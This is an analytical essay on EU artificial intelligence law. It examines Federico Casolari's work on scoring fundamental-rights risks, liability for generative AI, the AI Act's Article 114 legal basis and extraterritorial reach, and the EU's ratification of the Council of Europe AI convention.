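The amendment does not prescribe a scoring method, so all three proposals remain possible. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Ideas like these would now most obviously fit in the template and the guidelines.

### Can anyone put a score on a right?

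A breach of a fundamental right is unlawful, however useful the system that causes it. Scoring rights can make a breach look acceptable if the system is efficient enough. Casolari and his co-authors accept that nobody can fix the scores in advance and that attempts to rank EU rights have failed. They say they use numbers for clarity and that assessors could compare values without them. They could also point out that the Court of Justice already balances rights against each other.

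That is a good defence of balancing but a weaker defence of the formula. Without numbers, the range from 1 to 4 is meaningless, and the method is just a careful list of things to consider. The list is useful, especially because it covers how poverty, ethnicity and poor oversight can combine. It also partly addresses the worry that risk assessments are based on the average person and miss severe harm to a few.

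In the second and third uses, the scoring would be done by a company with an interest in a low score. Casolari and his co-authors raised the same problem about self-assessment in 2021, and he has since expressed doubts in his own name about companies balancing rights. Having the AI Office set the weights would help, but the company would still judge the severity of the harm and the strength of its own safeguards.

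Casolari and his co-authors concede that detailed assessments could deter investment at first. They suggest automating part of the work and starting with a few companies whose systems carry less risk. They expect more accurate risk tiers to save money in the long run, but they give no figures and do not test the method on a real system.

Other critics of the Act propose different changes. Mantelero (2025) considers a primarily risk-based approach weak because it does not centre the law on principles designed for AI. He wants a more coherent framework for the Act's various assessments, with clearer criteria for assessing the impact on rights. Novelli and colleagues keep risk at the centre and try to measure it better. Mantelero's criticism is more fundamental, because better measurement does not settle which harms a society should never accept. Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without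 Rights*, also worry about badly drawn risk tiers, but they consider a new risk-based approach unrealistic and look to codes of conduct and national rules for public authorities.

### Liability for generative AI

Casolari wrote *Generative AI in EU law* (2024) with Novelli, Hacker, Spedicato and Floridi. An author note credits him only with the section on liability, which he shared with Novelli and Hacker. The other sections propose a data protection exemption for training AI on sensitive data, respect for copyright holders who opt out of AI training, and strict cybersecurity duties for all general-purpose AI.

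The liability section compares two directives that the Commission proposed in September 2022. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The AI Liability Directive dealt with claims based on fault, in which the victim has to show that someone breached a duty of care.

Both claims are hard to prove when the company has the evidence and nobody can easily explain what the AI system did. To help victims, the proposals allowed a claimant with a plausible case to ask a court to order disclosure of evidence. Courts would also make certain presumptions, which the defendant could rebut.

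A job applicant who believed that an AI recruitment tool had rejected her unlawfully could have asked for the relevant records under the AI Liability Directive. If the company had refused a court's order to provide them, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. Under certain conditions, the court could also have presumed that the breach caused the tool's decision.

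Novelli and colleagues welcome much of this. The new product rules cover AI systems, including defects that arise from what a system learns after sale. The fault rules would have covered violations of fundamental rights and claims against non-professional users. They also cite a survey in which 33% of firms named liability as a top external obstacle to adopting AI, but it dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, so it is little guide to generative AI.

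Their main criticism is that both proposals rely on the AI Act, which they think fits large language models badly. The Act gives providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties, such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

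Casolari and his co-authors argue that computing power is only a partial sign of danger because it does not capture the quality of training, the model's design, its use, or how several models might interact. They add that models trained with 10^23 or 10^24 operations can be just as risky, and that developers are making smaller models with similar abilities. They are right, but a company can check a computing threshold before it releases a model. The Commission can also adjust the threshold or designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

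They recommend extending disclosure and the presumption of a causal link to all general-purpose models, since providers already have to keep documentation on them. They would allow exemptions to avoid overburdening harmless uses. For example, using a language model to help screen CVs may be less risky than letting it conduct interviews. They also suggest exempting models in whole fields such as video games, the kind of broad category the two risk papers criticise.

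The paper is inconsistent about what the AI Liability Directive would have covered. It first presents both disclosure and the presumption of a causal link as limited to high-risk systems, but later describes the proposal as also covering some opaque systems that are not high-risk. The proposal limited only disclosure orders to high-risk systems. Courts could have presumed a causal link for other AI systems if proving it was excessively difficult.

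It is also hard to decide whether a language model is defective or its provider at fault. Both proposals treat certain breaches of the AI Act as evidence of this. But under the Act, providers are expected to foresee risks from a system's intended purpose, and a language model may have no single purpose. Casolari and his co-authors would look instead at whether developers control the randomness of the output, for example by restricting the choice of the next word, and whether they monitor the model and warn users about uncertain answers. Monitoring and warnings seem the better test, because a model with less random output may give the same wrong answer every time.

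Disclosure also works only if the evidence exists. The product liability proposal applies to all AI systems, but the Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk ones. Neither proposal specifies what a company must hand over. Casolari and his co-authors suggest a report of the incident with its exact time, logs of the user's interactions, and documentation of the training data, possibly with an independent audit.

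Victims must first know that an AI system has harmed them, so the authors also want companies to report possible harm themselves. They propose incentives such as partnerships with auditors. That seems optimistic, because such a report could lead to a lawsuit.

### What remains of the liability proposals

The AI Liability Directive never became law. In September 2024, a study for the European Parliament also recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). But in February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw it, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The notice of withdrawal appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

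The proposed changes to that directive therefore have no law to amend, though they could be useful if the EU tries again. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talked with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal, amid renewed calls for legislation. Later in October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

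The Product Liability Directive passed in October 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money that the agent loses. Discrimination alone is also not grounds for a claim under the directive, so the rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws.

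The criticism of the 10^25 threshold still applies, because the 2026 amendment left that article of the AI Act unchanged. The criticism about missing evidence has become more pressing, because victims will be able to seek disclosure under the new product rules from December 2026, but the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems will not start until at least a year later.

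## What does he argue about the AI Act in his own name?

Casolari's main work on the AI Act as sole author is *A Constitutionally Oriented Reading of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 17-page chapter in Luca Mezzetti's edited volume *Science, Technology and Law* (2024). The volume grew out of a February 2024 seminar at Bologna, but the chapter covers the final text of the Act, published that July. Casolari considers how the Act fits the EU's constitutional framework and leaves commentary on individual rules to others. Most scholars approach this question through rights and values, which he thinks is reasonable, but he adds two subjects closer to his earlier work: the division of powers between the EU and its member states, and the roles of companies and national authorities.

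He has also appeared at AI events as head of department. The programme for a January 2026 event in Bologna on parliaments, democracy and AI lists him as giving institutional greetings, not a paper (Università di Bologna, *Parlamenti*, 2026).

### From strategic autonomy to digital sovereignty

The chapter begins with the doctrine of strategic autonomy, which started in EU foreign and security policy and has since become, in Casolari's word, a "mantra". The EU institutions extended it to digital policy around the time of the pandemic. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the heads of state and government broadened the claim at Versailles, promising to build "European sovereignty" in general. That December, the EU institutions proclaimed a declaration on digital rights that calls for "digital sovereignty in an open manner".

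Casolari had already studied the doctrine's effect on security in *Supranational Security and National Security* (2023), where he argued that the EU's more assertive stance had changed how it and its member states interact in that field. In the AI chapter he calls digital sovereignty "self-proclaimed", a more distant tone than that of the 2021 joint paper, which recommended ways to strengthen it.

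He links the AI Act to digital sovereignty because it shares the "human-centric" language of the EU's other digital policies and refers to the declaration on digital rights. He also counts 105 uses of "fundamental right" or "fundamental rights" in the text. This is good evidence of what lawmakers wanted to stress, but weaker evidence that they were pursuing sovereignty, since a government can protect rights without wanting to depend less on others. Patroni Griffi (2026) also connects the two in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, moving from the AI Act, under the heading of "applied constitutionalism", to the conditions for European digital sovereignty.

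### A market power used to protect rights

The AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU bring national laws closer together so that the internal market can work. The Act also cites Article 16, on personal data, but only for a few rules, such as limits on police use of live facial recognition.

Casolari accepts that the Act serves the market. His concern is that the EU has no general power to protect fundamental rights, only a duty to respect them when it uses the powers it does have. He concludes that a law adopted under a market power should not be primarily about rights. Because the AI Act is so concerned with them, he thinks lawmakers have in effect reinterpreted Article 114 to assert the EU's digital sovereignty.

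This matters to the member states because the treaties do little to limit the EU's powers if a market power can support any law with some connection to the market. Casolari asks how far the EU can use the power this way under the present treaties without "producing cracks" in the division of powers, but he does not say that the Act is invalid.

He also discusses a judgment that suggests the opposite. In February 2022 the Court of Justice rejected Hungary's challenge to a regulation that lets the EU withhold money from states whose breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. The EU had adopted the regulation under its power to make financial rules, and the Court held that the EU must be able to defend its values within the limits of its powers. Casolari takes this as a hint that values can "reshape" the scope of a legal basis. But protecting a budget is a fairly ordinary use of a power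 over financial rules, so the Court's reasoning may not extend to the AI Act.

The tobacco cases, which he does not discuss, are a bigger problem for his argument. In 2000 the Court struck down a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because much of the ban did not help the market function. But it added that lawmakers can use their power to pass market laws even if public health was decisive in their choices, as long as the measure meets the conditions for such a law. The AI Act looks fairly safe by that standard, because 27 different sets of AI rules would obstruct trade. There is still some doubt, because Article 114 requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in health, safety, the environment and consumer protection, but does not mention fundamental rights.

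Other scholars Casolari cites have noticed the same expansion. Bruno De Witte describes Article 114 as the most powerful tool for expanding EU legislation. Etteldorf objected to its use for the European Media Freedom Act, whose focus Etteldorf considered cultural rather than economic. Dubout found that the protection of EU rights increasingly goes beyond the EU's powers in borderline cases, and that the Court uses those rights to compensate for the limits on those powers. The AI Act is a recent example of this long-standing practice, and Casolari himself says it is no surprise.

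### Companies that weigh rights

Casolari's next concern is how much the Act leaves to companies. He cites Article 9, under which the provider of a high-risk AI system must:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- minimise risks while finding "an appropriate balance" in how it carries out the Act's requirements;
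- make sure that it can judge the remaining risk to be acceptable.

The provider of a recruitment tool would therefore have to decide how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. Casolari points out that such risks are hard to predict and that protecting rights is usually a job for public authorities. He sees precedents in other areas of EU law that impose duties of care on companies, and he thinks the almost state-like role of the technology giants is a reason for the duties. But he doubts that the solution will work. It might strengthen the companies instead, which would undermine the digital sovereignty that the Act is supposed to promote.

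Dunn and De Gregorio give a rather different picture in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), where they compare three EU laws by who assesses the risk. Under the GDPR, the organisation that handles the data assesses the risk and chooses the safeguards, which they call a bottom-up approach. The Digital Services Act is a hybrid, because lawmakers sort online services into tiers but leave the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The AI Act is top-down. Lawmakers decide which uses are too dangerous and which are high-risk, and companies either comply or don't. Dunn and De Gregorio mention the risk management duty in Article 9, but they consider the discretion it leaves "very residual" because so many detailed rules surround it.

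Casolari cites another article by the same two scholars for this objection but doesn't answer it. In part, they are describing a different decision. Lawmakers choose the tier, but the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and for someone rejected by a recruitment tool, the provider's judgement may matter more. Dunn and De Gregorio were also writing about the 2021 proposal, but the exemption in Article 6(3) of the final Act gives companies some say over the tier as well.

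However, companies have had to assess risks to people's rights under the GDPR since 2018, so the practice is less new than Casolari's doubts might suggest. Technical standards may also leave companies with fewer decisions to make. That would not reassure Almada and Radu, whom he quotes, because they doubt that standard-setting bodies can legitimately write rules on fundamental rights.

Casolari also co-wrote the 2024 paper that offered companies a formula for weighing rights under Article 9. He cites it in the chapter as further reading, but does not say whether the formula would ease his doubts. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so there is no practical experience to settle the matter.

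### The platypus

Casolari ends by comparing the AI Act to a platypus, quoting a long description of the animal from 1802 that mentions its webbed feet and duck's bill. He takes the image from Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who called the EU's regulation on screening foreign investment "a kind of platypus" in her March 2023 opinion in the *Xella* case.

The case began when a Hungarian minister blocked the sale of a quarry company to Xella Magyarország, another Hungarian company, because a company registered in Bermuda indirectly owned the buyer. According to CEE Legal Matters' *Romania*, the screening regulation, unlike an ordinary regulation, authorises states to act but does not oblige them to. Milek (2023) explains in *FDI Screening Regulation* that Ćapeta placed investment screening partly within trade policy, an exclusive EU power, and partly within the internal market, a shared one.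 In her view, the regulation "delegates" back to the states a power that they had lost under the Lisbon Treaty.

The Court disagreed with her about the regulation's scope. According to McDermott's *FDI Screening* (2023), it held in July 2023 that the regulation does not cover investments by companies established in the EU, even foreign-controlled ones. This does not affect the comparison, which is about the form of the law.

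Casolari thinks the AI Act has mutated in a similar way. It stretches the idea of a market law and gives companies an unusual role, and its application depends on a "plethora" of national bodies. He suggests the Act could count as a "quasi-directive", because it is hard to argue that it creates a uniform standard. He had already written about the "hybridization" of EU legal tools in *EU Sanctions Policy* (2024), where he used the word for changes to sanctions instruments that help the EU preserve its strategic autonomy against new threats.

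The comparison describes well how the Act might work in practice, but it describes the Act's legal form poorly. The investment regulation leaves states free to do nothing, whereas the AI Act bans some systems and imposes detailed duties on companies everywhere in the EU. National authorities enforce many ordinary regulations, including the GDPR. The EU institutions also describe the Act differently. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the European Union states that the Act's rules are "generally based on full harmonisation" and apply directly unless the Act provides otherwise. Full harmonisation means that states cannot add their own rules on the matters the Act covers.

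Live facial recognition by the police in public places would have been a better example for Casolari. The Act bans it with a few exceptions, but each member state decides whether to allow those exceptions and needs a national law to do so. That part of the Act resembles the investment regulation. For the rest of the Act, his argument depends on how far the national authorities diverge.

### Beyond the EU's borders

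The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, and to some whose only link to the EU is that people there use their systems' output. Casolari and Mauro Gatti had earlier edited a collection on EU laws that apply abroad, *The Application of EU Law Beyond Its Borders* (2022), which came from a workshop for doctoral researchers.

In the introduction, Casolari and Gatti (2022) use legal scholar Joanne Scott's distinction between extraterritoriality and "territorial extension". A law is extraterritorial in the strict sense if something other than a link to the EU's territory triggers it. With territorial extension, a link to the territory triggers the law, but the regulator then has to consider what happens abroad. They found that most of the cases in the collection were territorial extension. EU rules can also spread through treaties or, without legal compulsion, through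 the "Brussels effect".

On these definitions, the AI Act is mostly territorial extension, because a sale or use in the EU triggers it. The rule on output has the weakest link to the EU, since a company abroad may have to comply even if it never put its system on the EU market. Other countries have sometimes objected that such laws infringe their sovereignty, though the EU can reply that it is regulating effects on its own territory.

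Casolari's worry in the AI chapter is about purpose. Laws that reach abroad are nothing new for the EU, but he thinks their reach takes on a different meaning when the EU uses them to assert its sovereignty. Article 3(5) of the Treaty on European Union commits the EU to "the strict observance and the development of international law". He therefore argues that its ambition to make the AI Act a global standard should not impede international instruments. He names two United Nations General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one on safe and trustworthy AI and one on helping countries build AI capacity, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU.)

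To support this, he quotes his warning in the sanctions chapter that the new assertiveness repeats the problems of the autonomy doctrine, under which the EU decides for itself how international law enters its legal order. In the AI chapter he adds that this multiplies the risk of conflict between international law and the EU legal order.

Some parts of Casolari's argument are better supported than others. In *EU Trade Policy between Constitutional Openness and Strategic Autonomy*, Kübek and Mancini also find a strict duty in the treaties to comply with international law, but they conclude that the EU has discretion over how far it pursues multilateral cooperation. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the EU could hardly breach one by promoting its own law. Casolari's better argument relies on the treaty's reference to the "development" of international law, though this is harder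 to enforce. Strategic autonomy can also include multilateral cooperation. Hoffmeister's *Strategic autonomy in the European Union's external relations law* (2023) defines it as striving for multilateral solutions while being able to take "lawful action alone".

The danger that the AI Act will crowd out international rules also depends on whether other countries copy it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) credits the Act with "setting a standard globally". Casolari mentions doubts about this and cites Almada and Radu, who argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act could even reduce the global reach of EU policy. If these doubts are right, the danger is smaller.

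### The Council of Europe convention

The EU has since joined the convention that worried Casolari. The Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). By late October, the EU was the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified (Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe members (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*).

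The EU has joined the convention, but the Council of the European Union decided that the EU would implement it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. Casolari had pointed out in 2024 that the convention would rank above the AI Act, because treaties concluded by the EU rank above its legislation. A court could therefore interpret the Act in light of the convention. In practice, though, authorities and companies in the EU will mostly have to look at the Act.

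The decision also supports his argument about Article 114 more strongly than anything in the chapter does. The EU used that power to regulate the market, together with the procedure for concluding treaties, to join a convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also claimed the exclusive right to join, reasoning that the convention largely overlaps with the AI Act and might affect EU rules, and that in such cases the treaties let only the EU conclude an agreement. The 27 member states therefore cannot join the convention in their own names, because of a law adopted under a power they share with the EU.

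All 27 EU member states belong to the Council of Europe, so the three ratifications needed from its members must now come from the other 19. This could delay the convention, although 15 of those 19 have signed it.

The member states have kept some influence. Each can send a representative with the EU delegation to meetings of the convention's parties, under the duty of sincere cooperation that Casolari spent years studying. The EU will also ask for 27 votes there. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join the convention alongside the EU after all.
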